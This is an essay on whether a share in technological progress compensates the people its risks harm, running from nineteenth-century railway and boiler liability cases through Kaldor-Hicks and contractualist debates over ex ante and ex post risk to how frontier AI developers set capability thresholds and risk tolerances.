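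Bramwell also accepted a limited version of the mutual-right argument. Neighbours burn weeds, empty cesspools and make a noise when they repair their houses, and he thought the law should let them do so under a rule of "live and let live". Each causes the others about as much trouble as he suffers, and the trouble is small. Earl applied similar reasoning to a boiler that had gone through half a dozen buildings, although Losee had no boiler and so did not expose his neighbours to the same risk in return.

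### How the courts divided

English courts followed Bramwell in some cases but not others. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through disused shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been negligent, but in 1866 an appeal court held him liable, on the principle that anyone who collects something on his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868. Earl discussed the decision at length and refused to follow it, because American courts required proof of fault when a dam burst or a fire spread.

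A year later, in *Hammersmith and City Railway Co v Brand* (1869), the House of Lords refused to compensate the owners of a house shaken by passing trains. The Act provided compensation for damage from building the railway but did not mention damage from using it, and the Lords held that without negligence the company owed nothing for the vibration. Bramwell had advised them to award compensation. He argued that passengers, who benefited from the railway, would pay for the damage through their fares, and that if fares could not cover it, the railway was not worth having.

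The Lords were extending an older line of cases. vLex's *Chamberlain v West End of London Railway* quotes an argument that an English court accepted in 1832, that "some public benefit is to be sacrificed to the greater public benefit" of a large undertaking. This justification is more candid than Earl's, because anyone who makes it admits that somebody loses and does not claim that she has received anything in return. Other judges would not let national progress outweigh a private right at all. Probe International's *Appendix B* describes a dispute over a polluted river in which the defence argued that private interests must yield to the country's. Vice-Chancellor Page Wood called this an "extreme position" and held that his task was to decide who had which rights.

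In the railway cases, whether the company had to pay often depended on the wording of a statute rather than on how much the victim shared in the general good. Wilde recounts that in 1860 the appeal court reversed Bramwell's decision on the Taff Vale fire, because Parliament had authorised the company to run locomotives and the company had taken every precaution. But the Festiniog Railway had to pay for a burnt haystack and the building that housed it, because its 1832 Act did not mention steam locomotives.

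Prussia adopted Bramwell's position in law before he argued for it. Brüggemeier's *Risk and Strict Liability* (2012) describes a law of 1838 that made railway companies pay for damage unless they could prove that the victim was at fault or that an unavoidable outside event had caused it, and the dangerous nature of railways did not count as such an event. Prussia had only 34 kilometres of track at the time. German lawyers later defended strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, on the ground that society may pursue technical progress only if whoever takes the risk guarantees to pay for the harm. The rule did not prevent Germany from building a very large railway network.

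Who pays for damage may also affect how much of it occurs. English railway companies resisted fitting spark arrestors, which catch hot cinders before they leave the chimney, saying the devices weakened the draught and hampered the engine. In 1900 a farmer sued the Great Western Railway over six acres of burnt oats. The company had been testing an improved smokebox for six years but had fitted it to only a tenth of its engines. According to Wilde, the judge told the jury that foreign railways used such equipment to "protect their own pockets", since they typically had to pay for fires without proof of fault. The farmer won. In a similar case the next year, the railway won after its witnesses said that foreign trains, fuels and gradients were different.

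Payment can also make victims less careful. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that a farmer who is always paid in full for burnt crops has no reason to plant them farther from the railway. This matters less when the victim could have done little to prevent the damage. A farmer can plant turnips beside the track instead of oats, but Losee could not have done much to protect a street of buildings from a 27,000-pound boiler.

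### Did accident victims subsidise industry?

Earl's ruling was part of a larger change. According to Gifford, legal scholars usually agree that American personal injury law moved from strict liability to negligence between about 1820 and 1870. The historian Morton Horwitz, in *The Transformation of American Law* (1977), described the new rules as a subsidy to industry. A company that does not pay for its accidents has lower costs, and the victims bear the difference. States had already helped canal builders with monopolies and borrowed money, but large cash grants to railways would have required higher taxes and an open political fight. A change in legal doctrine attracted less attention. Another historian, Lawrence Friedman, thought judges shared a widespread enthusiasm for railways, and he saw no conspiracy among them. Farmers and merchants also wanted railways to get their goods to market.

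Gary Schwartz disputed this account in 1981, after reading court decisions from New Hampshire and California. He found elements of negligence law from before 1830, which made the change look more gradual. The courts he studied were reluctant to accept economic reasons as an excuse for taking risks, and they often applied the rules generously to people injured by railways. Gifford objects that Schwartz left out the states that dominated the country's industry and law: Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and New York, where Earl's decision was made.

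Richard Posner, who surveyed opinions from 1875 to 1905, also found no systematic bias towards industry. He concluded that the rules were broadly designed to prevent accidents where prevention cost less than the accidents. Gifford replies that this is compatible with Horwitz's view, since courts may have given up strict liability because they expected it to stop railways and factories worth building.

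The opinions support both sides. In 1853 the Supreme Court of Tennessee wrote that it wanted "the most perfect safety" for passengers, and also rules reasonable enough that people would keep investing in railways. Earl's insistence that "we must have factories" seems to fit Horwitz's account of judges, but a jury found the paper company liable under the same rule. The rule's effect matters more here than the judges' motives. When an accident happened despite reasonable care, the negligence rule left the loss with the victim, while strict liability would have passed it to the company and, through prices, to its customers. Earl assumed that the general good made up for this loss. Historians disagree about what judges did and why, but resolving that dispute would not show whether he was right.

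### Kaldor, Hicks and the long run

Bramwell had argued that gainers who can pay should pay. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor separated the question of whether gainers could compensate losers from the question of whether they should. His example was the repeal in 1846 of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports into Britain. Repeal made bread cheaper but reduced landlords' rents. Kaldor reasoned that if the gainers could cover the landlords' losses, economists could say that repeal had increased the country's wealth. He considered whether to compensate the landlords a political question, on which economists had no special authority. John Hicks adopted this test of hypothetical compensation the same year, and it now bears both men's names.

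A landlord who lost from a change and was never paid was still poorer. Hicks offered a partial answer in *The Rehabilitation of Consumers' Surplus* (1941). If a community made every change that passed the compensation test and no change that failed it, he saw a "strong probability" that almost everyone would eventually be better off than under some other policy, though he could not promise this for everyone. People who lost from one change would probably gain from others. Harold Hotelling had made a similar claim about public works programmes in 1938, noting that it depends on the benefits being spread roughly at random.

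An invented example shows why the condition matters. A town of 1,000 people goes through a series of changes, each of which gives 600 people £300 each and costs the other 400 people £200 each. Every change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the gains total £180,000 and the losses total £80,000. The losers might be picked by chance each time, or they might be the same 400 people every time.

| Number of changes | Share of people worse off overall, if chance decides who loses | Share worse off overall, if the same people always lose | Total loss of each constant loser |
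|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | £200 |
| 10 | About 5% | 40% | £2,000 |
| 25 | About 1% | 40% | £5,000 |

The average gain after 25 changes is £2,500 a person in both versions. Hicks's prediction comes true when losses fall at random, because almost everyone gains more from the other changes than they lost. When the same people keep losing, each change leaves them worse off, but the Kaldor-Hicks test still approves all 25.

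Real technologies fall somewhere between the two. Sparks from trains burned the crops of people who farmed beside railways, year after year, and coupling accidents killed railwaymen, not shareholders. But these groups also gained from cheaper goods that arrived by train. To apply Hicks's claim to them, someone would have to show that these gains outweighed their losses.

Hicks was also writing about incomes. A person who loses £200 this year can make it up later, but someone killed by the first change gains nothing from the next 24. For deaths, his claim can hold only ex ante, before anyone knows who will die. Whether that answers the complaint of someone who then dies is a question for moral philosophy.

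### Cars, vaccines and economic growth

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, turned the exchange into a thought experiment in *Ideals, Beliefs, Attitudes, and the Law* (1985). An evil deity offers a society any gift it wants that will make life more pleasant, except one that saves lives. In return, the deity will kill a thousand young men and women every year. When his students refused the offer, Calabresi asked them how the gift differed from the car.

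Here the benefits of the harmful technology itself have to justify the deaths. Calabresi told the story to show that societies make such exchanges but avoid openly admitting it, not to defend cars. Someone can still consistently refuse the deity's offer and accept cars, because the deity demands a fixed number of lives, whereas driving has become much less deadly. Cars also save some lives, for example by getting people to hospital.

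Peter Huber, whose complaint about the strict treatment of new products came up earlier, applied a similar comparison to lawsuits. His essay "The Bhopalization of American Tort Law" (National Academy of Engineering, 1986) is named after the chemical leak at Bhopal, India. In a section called *Regressive Incentives*, he argued that lawsuits can make people less safe by driving useful products off the market. He cited vaccines, whose makers faced heavy claims even when they had followed official requirements. Huber concluded that when a product removes more risk than it adds, the public is safest if the law absolves the maker, even though the injury is real and its cause is known.

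Suppose a vaccine given to a million children prevents 100 deaths and causes one, for which the maker must pay £5 million. That adds £5 to the price of each dose. If the increase leads 3 per cent of families to go without, about three more children die than if the maker had paid nothing. Bramwell's principle appears to fail here, because making the maker of a beneficial product pay for its harm leads to more deaths. The families together gain far more than £5 million, so the money to compensate the victim exists, but the maker has to raise it through a price that some families cannot or will not pay. A public fund could pay the victim without raising the price.

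Huber reached much the same conclusion. He wrote that the interests of future consumers are directly opposed to those of people the product has already injured, and he did not claim that the lives a vaccine saves already compensate a child it injures. Elsewhere in his essay, the National Academy of Engineering's *Compensating Victims* (1986), he proposed administrative schemes to pay victims quickly, without long court battles. For products that expose many people to a small risk, his model was workers' compensation. For rare but very large accidents, it was the Price-Anderson Act, which provides insurance for nuclear accidents. He believed a similar law for the chemical industry would already have paid $600 million for Bhopal. He also wanted fixed limits on liability, so victims of a large enough accident could still bear some of the loss.

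The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based his version of the argument on technology in general. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he argued that people discover how to be safe largely by trial and error, and that a society which forbids every new danger also loses the protections it would have found. Economic growth pays for hospitals, sound buildings and clean water, so richer societies are usually safer. Wildavsky accepted that making a society safer overall can leave some of its members exposed to danger. His evidence is therefore relevant to whether the average person becomes safer, but much less so to what a society owes those members, or to whether a particular risky product contributes enough to growth to justify the deaths it causes.

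The economist Tyler Cowen extended the case for growth much further into the future in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He argued that societies should aim for the highest sustainable rate of growth, using a broad measure of wealth that includes leisure and the environment, and should count the welfare of future people as much, or nearly as much, as that of people alive now. Small differences in growth rates compound. After a century, an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about 7.2 times its original size, while one that grows by 1 per cent is only about 2.7 times. Cowen thinks a gap that large will eventually leave nearly everyone in the faster-growing society better off, which is close to what Hicks predicted.

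Cowen's argument is more persuasive as a reason to want growth than as a reply to someone harmed by the pursuit of it. After 10 years the faster-growing economy is only about 10 per cent larger than the slower one, so most of the benefit goes to people not yet born. Cowen also holds that societies should pursue growth only within the limits of nearly absolute human rights. A defender of a deadly technology who relies on him must therefore first show that imposing the risk violates nobody's rights.

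## When does a share in progress compensate someone who is harmed?

A share in progress can compensate people for living with a small risk, but not those the risk kills. Someone who dies early may have received little benefit from technology and can receive no more. Philosophers disagree about whether the benefit she could have expected beforehand justifies exposing her to the risk.

### What the victim has already received

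Robert Nozick gave the standard definition of full compensation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A payment fully compensates someone for another person's act if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the act. Endörfer adopts this definition in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) and treats death as a harm that nobody can compensate.

Under Nozick's definition, benefits that a victim would have had anyway do not compensate her. Suppose a driverless lorry kills a woman of 30 who would otherwise have lived to 80. The relevant comparison under that definition is with her life without the lorry, so she has lost 50 years. A defender of progress could reply that she was compensated in advance, because without vaccines and clean water she might have died as a child, and so technology as a whole may have left her better off. But the lorry company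 did not supply her vaccines, and she would have had them if the company had never existed.

Even a benefactor cannot use past help to justify a later harm. A surgeon who saves a girl's life when she is 10 has no right to kill her at 30, even though she has had 20 years she would otherwise have missed. Past benefits could count as compensation only if they were inseparable from the present danger, so that nobody could have had vaccines without also accepting lorries. Otherwise, a defender of the argument has to rely on what lorries themselves offered the woman, which was a better prospect before the accident.

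### Justifying a policy to each person

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is the moral theory that deals most directly with the complaint of someone who is harmed. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A policy must therefore be justifiable to each person it affects, including the person who fares worst under it.

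Two rules determine what counts as a reasonable rejection. Under the individualist restriction, only each individual's own reasons count, so many people's small complaints cannot be added up to outweigh one person's large complaint. Under the greater burden principle, you cannot reasonably reject a policy because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. In Scanlon's example, Jones, a technician, is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon concludes that the station must rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

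Leaving Jones under the equipment might pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, but that doesn't justify it to Jones. The argument that progress compensates its victims at least concerns the right person, since its premise is that the victim herself has gained. Contractualists disagree about when to measure her gain. Ex ante contractualists base each person's complaint on her prospects before anyone acts, so they count a 1 in 1,000 chance of death as a small burden. If somebody is almost certain to die, ex post contractualists give that person's complaint full weight, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

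### A million people and ten deaths

Suppose a million 40-year-olds can each expect to live another 40 years. A new technology would give each of them an extra month of life, perhaps by making the air cleaner, but it would also expose each to a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying soon in an accident. The accidents are independent, and no further precaution is available.

A person who died would lose 40 years, or 480 months. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death is therefore an expected loss of 0.0048 months, or about three and a half hours. Each person gains a month, so her expected gain is about 200 times her expected loss.

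| | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each person, beforehand | 1 month | 3.5 hours |
| Each of about 999,990 survivors, afterwards | 1 month | None |
| Each of about 10 people who die, afterwards | None | 40 years |

About ten people will die, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. On the ex ante reading, the technology is easy to justify because everyone has a strong reason to want it. On the ex post reading, ten people would each lose 40 years so that others could each gain a month. The months gained by different people may not be added together, so the ten have by far the strongest complaint, and so the technology is impermissible.

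The verdict changes if the same average gain is distributed differently. Suppose the technology gives each person a 1 in 480 chance of being saved from a death that would have cost her 40 years, instead of giving everyone a month. The average gain is still a month, but it now consists of about 2,080 lives saved. Without the technology, those people would have complaints as strong as those of the ten people it kills. Scanlon allows numbers to break ties between equally serious complaints, so the ex post reading would now permit the technology. It is therefore much less restrictive of medicines than of machines that bring small conveniences to many people.

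### The case for judging beforehand

The main defence of the ex ante reading is Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. His central example is a virus that will kill a million children unless officials vaccinate them. As Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains it, the officials can choose from three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
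- The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.
- The third completely protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the officials know.

Frick asks what the officials would do if they were treating just one child, Ann. Rüger illustrates the answer by giving a life in full health a value of 10, death a value of 0, and life with a paralysed leg a value of 8. The paralysing vaccine is then worth 8 to Ann, and the risky one is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine for her, and the same is true of every other child. If the officials choose it, they can tell each child that they did what was best for her, given what they knew. They could not say this to the 1,000 named children if they chose the third vaccine, although the risky one also leads to about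 1,000 deaths.

The same reasoning supports the technology in the million-person example. A guardian who cared about only one of the million people would accept it on her behalf, and so would the guardian of each of the others.

Taken alone, this argument could justify too much, since a lottery that picked a few people for fatal medical experiments might also improve everyone's prospects. Frick therefore adds a "decomposition test", which requires each stage of a policy at which somebody acts to be justifiable to everyone, given what people know by then. The lottery fails because, after the draw, the doctors would be killing a particular person who had nothing to gain.

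*Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2012) discusses Frances Kamm's ambulance cases, which show the same difference. Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But she thinks the town may not stop a driver from braking for a pedestrian in the road, even if five patients would die because the driver braked. When the town made the policy, speeding improved the pedestrian's own chance of survival, but once she is in front of the ambulance, it no longer does. For the same reason, a manufacturer that discovers which customers a defect will kill cannot defend its silence on the grounds that the product was worth the risk when they bought it.

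James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also recommends the ex ante reading. He points out that the risk from one trip to the shops may be too small for a driver to consider, while the risk over thousands of trips matters to whoever makes the traffic rules. In a passage Endörfer quotes, he argues that people accept speeding ambulances because each of them may need one someday. He appeals to each person's own advantage, not to the total number of lives saved.

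### The case for judging afterwards

Scanlon originally favoured the ex post reading. In 1982 he argued that the people who fare worst under a principle may still have reasonable grounds to reject it, even if a self-interested person with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position would choose it, because good odds beforehand do not change how badly those people end up.

Fried objects that this reasoning would forbid almost everything. If a vaccine kills one person in a million and a health service gives it to 10 million people, about ten will die. Each of them would reject the programme if she could foresee her death. The future victims of bridges, road traffic and most other useful activities would reject those activities for the same reason. Fried calls this result "moral gridlock", a phrase she takes from the economist John Broome.

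The ex post verdict can also depend on how many people a decision covers. In the million-person example, a death is nearly certain. If 1,000 towns of 1,000 people each decided separately, each town would have only about a 1 per cent chance of any death. If the ex post reading applies only when a death is nearly certain, every town could adopt the technology. About ten people would then die, the same as if a national government had adopted it for everyone, and each person's risk and benefit would also be the same. Supporters of the ex post reading could instead discount the complaint by the chance that somebody dies. But a 1 per cent chance of losing 480 months is still equivalent to losing nearly five months, which is more than the one month each resident would gain, so the town would have to forgo that gain.

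Fried does not think the ex ante reading rescues contractualism either. When people have similar prospects, whatever is best for each person beforehand usually also produces the largest expected total, so contractualists reach the same conclusions as the cost-benefit analysts they oppose. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* adds that ex ante contractualism suits only a small set of stylised cases. Scanlon has nevertheless moved towards the ex ante reading, and Rüger reports that Scanlon credited an earlier version of Frick's article for the change.

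### Does it matter that nobody knows who will die?

Rüger's main objection is that ignorance should not make a killing easier to justify. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is ordinary glass, and the other 25 are heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta, who will die, or at the other 25, who will be slightly but permanently disfigured by flying glass. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. Contractualists would spare Zeta, because her loss is far greater than anyone else's.

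Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is behind the ordinary glass. Rüger values a disfigured life at 9.5 out of 10. If the villain shoots at the 25 heavy boxes, each hostage's expected value is (1 × 10 + 25 × 9.5) ÷ 26, or 9.52. If he shoots at the ordinary box, it is (25 × 10 + 1 × 0) ÷ 26, or 9.62. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger finds it hard to believe that painting the glass could justify this, since one person still dies to spare others a minor injury.

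One answer distinguishes a victim who is already determined but unknown from one who is still to be determined by chance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) develops this idea with two cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In both, a government must either let one known man lose a leg or do something that will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. In the first case, dust will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. In the second, a giant roulette wheel will determine the victim at random.

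Steuwer argues that the Californian with the predisposition can object to a certain death, because she is already the one who will die even though nobody knows her name. In the roulette case, each Californian really has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, so the government may take the risk. By the same reasoning, you should spare the person behind the ordinary glass, since she is already in the box.

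Steuwer's distinction matters for real technologies. If a new drug kills patients at random, each may have had good prospects, but if it kills only those with an undetected heart defect, they never stood to gain from it. The company could honestly tell them that the drug had seemed a good bet, but not that it had been one. The distinction may be hard to apply to accidents that depend partly on chance and partly on facts nobody knows, such as a weak bolt in a particular car.

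Supporters of the ex post reading can also resist Frick's step from one child to a million, because giving the risky vaccine to a million children will almost certainly kill somebody, while giving it only to Ann probably won't. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they face. This would give some weight to the ten deaths in the million-person example without ignoring how small each person's risk was.

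Frick himself accepts that the ex ante reading can go too far. In another of his examples, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on safety work that would cut 100 other miners' risk of death from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. He would rescue the trapped miner, who faces certain death, although the safety work would save an expected two lives. With 1,000 other miners, it would save an expected 20, and Frick agrees that at some number the company should choose the safety work. To explain why, he has to appeal to the total loss of life, a kind of reason that contractualism excludes.

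The ex ante reading is more convincing when accidents strike at random and everyone shares the gain. Forbidding the technology in the million-person example would deny everyone something they had good reason to want. But this shows only that the ten people who die had no complaint against the decision to take the risk. They still do not end up better off, and the argument holds only if they shared in the expected gain.

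### When one group bears the risk and another takes the gain

The million-person example is much harder to defend if the benefits and dangers fall on different people. Suppose half of the million live beside the plant that makes the technology possible. Each of them has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying in an accident and gains nothing. The other half live far away, face no danger, and gain two months each.

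| | Everyone shares the risk and gain | One half bears the risk, the other takes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Total life gained, before subtracting deaths | About 83,000 years | About 83,000 years |
| Worst-placed person's prospects | Gains nearly a month | Loses about 7 hours |

Both versions have the same totals, so a cost-benefit analyst who counts only years of life would approve both. The argument that progress compensates its victims fails in the second version, because the people beside the plant do not share in the gain even beforehand.

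Ex ante contractualists could still disagree about whether to permit the plant. On a strict comparison of burdens, the neighbours could not reasonably reject the plant, because losing seven hours of expected life is a much smaller complaint than missing two months. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, argues instead that regulators should permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can be expected to be worse off because of it. His example is fracking, which extracts gas by fracturing underground rock. He expected to face risks to his health and property but would not sell drilling rights, so he thought he could reasonably object to drilling nearby even if it benefited society overall.

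This rule could stop nearly all industry if it were applied to one project at a time, since almost any factory makes somebody's prospects slightly worse. Morgan-Knapp acknowledges this, noting that he would himself be worse off if everyone used such a veto and nobody could extract energy on a large scale. He says regulators can help a project meet the rule by imposing strict safety standards to protect the people who would otherwise lose, or by requiring the project to share some of its benefits with them.

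Sharing the benefits would cost little in the example. If people value a statistical life at £2 million, a 1 in 50,000 risk of death is worth £40. Paying £40 to each of the 500,000 neighbours would cost £20 million, or £40 for each person who gains two months of life. If the £2 million is spread evenly over 40 years of life, two months is worth about £8,300. A company that said it could not afford to pay the neighbours would therefore be implying that its technology was worth far less than it claimed.

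Nozick also objected that someone who is paid only enough to leave her no worse off gets none of the surplus from the exchange. Here the neighbours would receive £40 while the people far away would keep nearly £8,300 each. If the company had to ask the neighbours' permission, they could hold out for more. Full compensation can therefore remove a person's loss without giving her a fair share of the progress that her risk makes possible.

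### A fair exchange of risks

Another way to avoid a veto on every project is to judge a whole system of risks together. A person may lose from the power station near her home but gain from hospitals, roads and factories that endanger other people. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defended a version of this idea in 2013. According to Morgan-Knapp, Hansson thinks it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if two conditions hold. The exposure must belong to a social practice that persistently seeks justice, works to her advantage, and offers benefits she uses. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify it.

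Hansson's criterion is probably the best version of the claim that people share in "the general good", as Earl put it in Losee's case. A person at risk may lose from particular projects, but the exchange as a whole must benefit her, and she must have some say in it. Morgan-Knapp objects that Hansson does not explain how much concern for justice a practice must show, or what he means by justice. If the criterion is meant for deciding when a risk is unjust, using it cannot require us to know that already.

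The history of the car also suggests that people may not accept a risk just by using the benefits that come with it. And counting the benefits of a large system can hide an avoidable danger. A company could defend a badly maintained boiler by counting the benefits of every hospital in the country, although the hospitals would be just as useful if it repaired the boiler. The system should therefore include only benefits that would be lost if people refused the risk.

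### Paying for the risk or paying for the harm

Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why anyone should pay victims after an accident. He adapts a case from the philosopher Rahul Kumar in which falling aircraft debris tears off the arm of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people who gain nothing from air travel live under flight paths, and each has a 1 in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be hurt.

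Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. An airline could pay that amount to each person who is injured, or it could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and pay the injured nothing more. Both schemes would cost about $5 million and have the same expected value for each person at risk, so someone who cares only about expected value would have no reason to prefer either. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents was all the compensation he would get.

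Most people would rather have the insurance. Endörfer replies that the airline could offer a larger payment in advance, until people preferred the cash. This reply is weaker than he suggests. Suppose each person values the insurance at $2, but it costs the airline only 50 cents. If the airline pays everyone $2 in cash instead, the people at risk are no better off, while passengers pay four times as much. Passengers could therefore reasonably reject the cash scheme, even though each would lose only a little. Endörfer points out that insurance is not always cheaper, but it will be in many cases.

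Endörfer's argument about the reason for paying is stronger. If the case for compensation is that insurance is good value, the airline owes Jeb money because people wanted such a policy beforehand. Endörfer thinks the airline owes it because Jeb has lost an arm. Endörfer also considers whether a general duty to help people in need could solve the problem. If that duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it is generous enough to make up for his injury, the ex post reading would also permit air travel, so the ex ante reading would lose its main advantage.

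On the ex post reading, Jeb has no remaining complaint once he is fully paid, so air travel can continue. This makes the reading much less restrictive for injuries that money can repair, but payment does not solve the problem for deaths. If debris killed Jeb and nobody would suffer a comparable loss from a ban, Endörfer would forbid the flights unless there were a special justification. He accepts that this is demanding, and suggests that perhaps airlines should not fly over homes and builders should not start work if they expect a worker to die.

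Death also reverses part of the argument about timing. A payment to Jeb's family after he dies may support them and recognise what happened, but he cannot use it. Money or safety improvements that reached him before the accident are the only compensation he could have enjoyed himself. A company that exposes people to a risk of death therefore has reason both to share benefits with them in advance and to support their families afterwards.

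### Power over other people's risks

Payment does not always make a risk acceptable, even when it repairs all the harm. Endörfer imagines someone who points a six-chamber gun loaded with five bullets at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger, and then fully compensates the stranger for any injury. The stranger can still object to how the gunman treated her. Nozick noticed that people may fear an injury even if they know they will be fully compensated for it, and a scheme that pays only the injured does not compensate everyone else who was afraid.

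Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, identify another wrong in the relationship between those who impose a risk and those who bear it. They describe protests in Chandler, Arizona, in 2018, when residents slashed the tyres of self-driving test cars and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Since the car had not injured her son, she was objecting to the lack of consent rather than to an injury.

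Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that people are dominated when somebody else has unchecked power to expose them to danger. They draw on a tradition in political philosophy that uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may let the slave do whatever he likes, but the slave is not free because the master could change his mind at any time. Similarly, a company might expose people to a very small risk and give them large benefits, but they still depend on its goodwill if they cannot avoid, resist or contest its decisions.

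This objection applies to the million-person example even though everyone gains. Suppose the company's director alone decides to release the technology, keeps the accident data secret, and could raise the risk tenfold next year without asking anyone. People have a good bargain now, but they have no assurance that it will stay good and no way to reject a worse one, and more money would give them neither.

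The objection is more plausible as a demand for checks on whoever makes the decision than as a demand that every person consent to every risk, which would lead back to moral gridlock. An independent regulator could examine the data and stop the activity, and the people at risk could challenge the regulator's decisions. A vote may not be enough, because the majority may face much less danger than the minority, as in Cincinnati in 1923. Having checks also does not mean that a risk is small enough, because a well-supervised company can still impose a risk that leaves people worse off.

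### Conditions for the argument to work

The argument that progress compensates people is most defensible when all of these conditions hold:

- **Each person gains on balance.** Judged beforehand, the activity improves the prospects of every person it endangers. The gains include only what people would lose without the activity, not everything that technology has ever done for them.
- **The risks and gains are fairly spread.** No group bears most of the danger while another takes most of the benefit, and the same people do not lose from one project after another. Nobody knows, or could easily find out, who the victims will be.
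- **No cheaper precaution is left undone.** Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. A benefit that people could have had more safely does not justify the extra danger.
- **Victims receive actual payment where possible.** Whoever runs the activity pays injured people for their injuries and supports the families of those who die. The general good is not a substitute for money that the gainers could easily pay.
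- **Decision-makers are accountable.** People can learn what risks they face and challenge them, and somebody independent of the company can stop the activity.

When these conditions hold, a person whom the technology kills had no good complaint about being exposed to the risk. It does not follow that progress has repaid her. She has still lost the rest of her life, and her family may have a claim to payment.

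Many historical accidents do not meet even this weaker standard. Cars in American cities in the 1920s failed the conditions about fairness, precautions and accountability. Whatever benefits self-driving cars may later bring, Uber's test in Tempe failed the condition about precautions because the company had switched off some of the Volvo's own safety features.

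## Which baselines do frontier AI developers and regulators use?

Frontier AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do and rarely state how much harm they would accept. Some of these limits are set relative to the tools people had in 2021 or 2023, which is a fixed baseline. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also let them consider what rivals are doing when they decide what safeguards a model needs, which is a moving baseline. Regulators in Europe and California have so far let developers choose how much risk to accept.

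### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a developer treats a model as too dangerous to use without extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets one for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. A risk threshold would add a probability, for example by allowing a model to raise the yearly chance of such an attack by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

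Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they limit harm directly and because a company that has committed to a number will find it harder to justify a higher one to itself. Their main reservation is that risk is hard to estimate. A developer can test whether a model correctly answers questions about growing a virus, but to estimate the risk it must also guess how many people would misuse the answers, how many of them would succeed and how many people they would kill. A limit on estimated risk also gives the company a motive to produce low estimates. In 2024 they therefore recommended that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then make most decisions by testing for those capabilities.

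Most developers adopted the tests without choosing a risk threshold. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reported that no developer had explicitly set a "risk tolerance", a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. They argued that fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards determines the third.

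For example, suppose 20 people a year try to use a model for an attack, and 5 per cent of them would succeed without safeguards, which is one successful attack a year. If the tolerance is one successful attack in 100 years, the safeguards must stop 99 per cent of the attempts. If a better model raises the success rate to 10 per cent, they must stop 99.5 per cent. A company that never stated a tolerance could keep its safeguards at 99 per cent and describe them as unchanged, although the expected rate of successful attacks would have doubled to one in 50 years.

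*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, often because its policy used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The scores measure written policies, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

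### What developers compare their models with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could create new risks of severe harm, including biological and chemical capability. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. To judge how much a model speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its effect with what the company's own researchers could do in 2024.

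According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The condition on overall risk is weaker than it sounds because the competitor's model would already have raised that risk, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards without raising it further.

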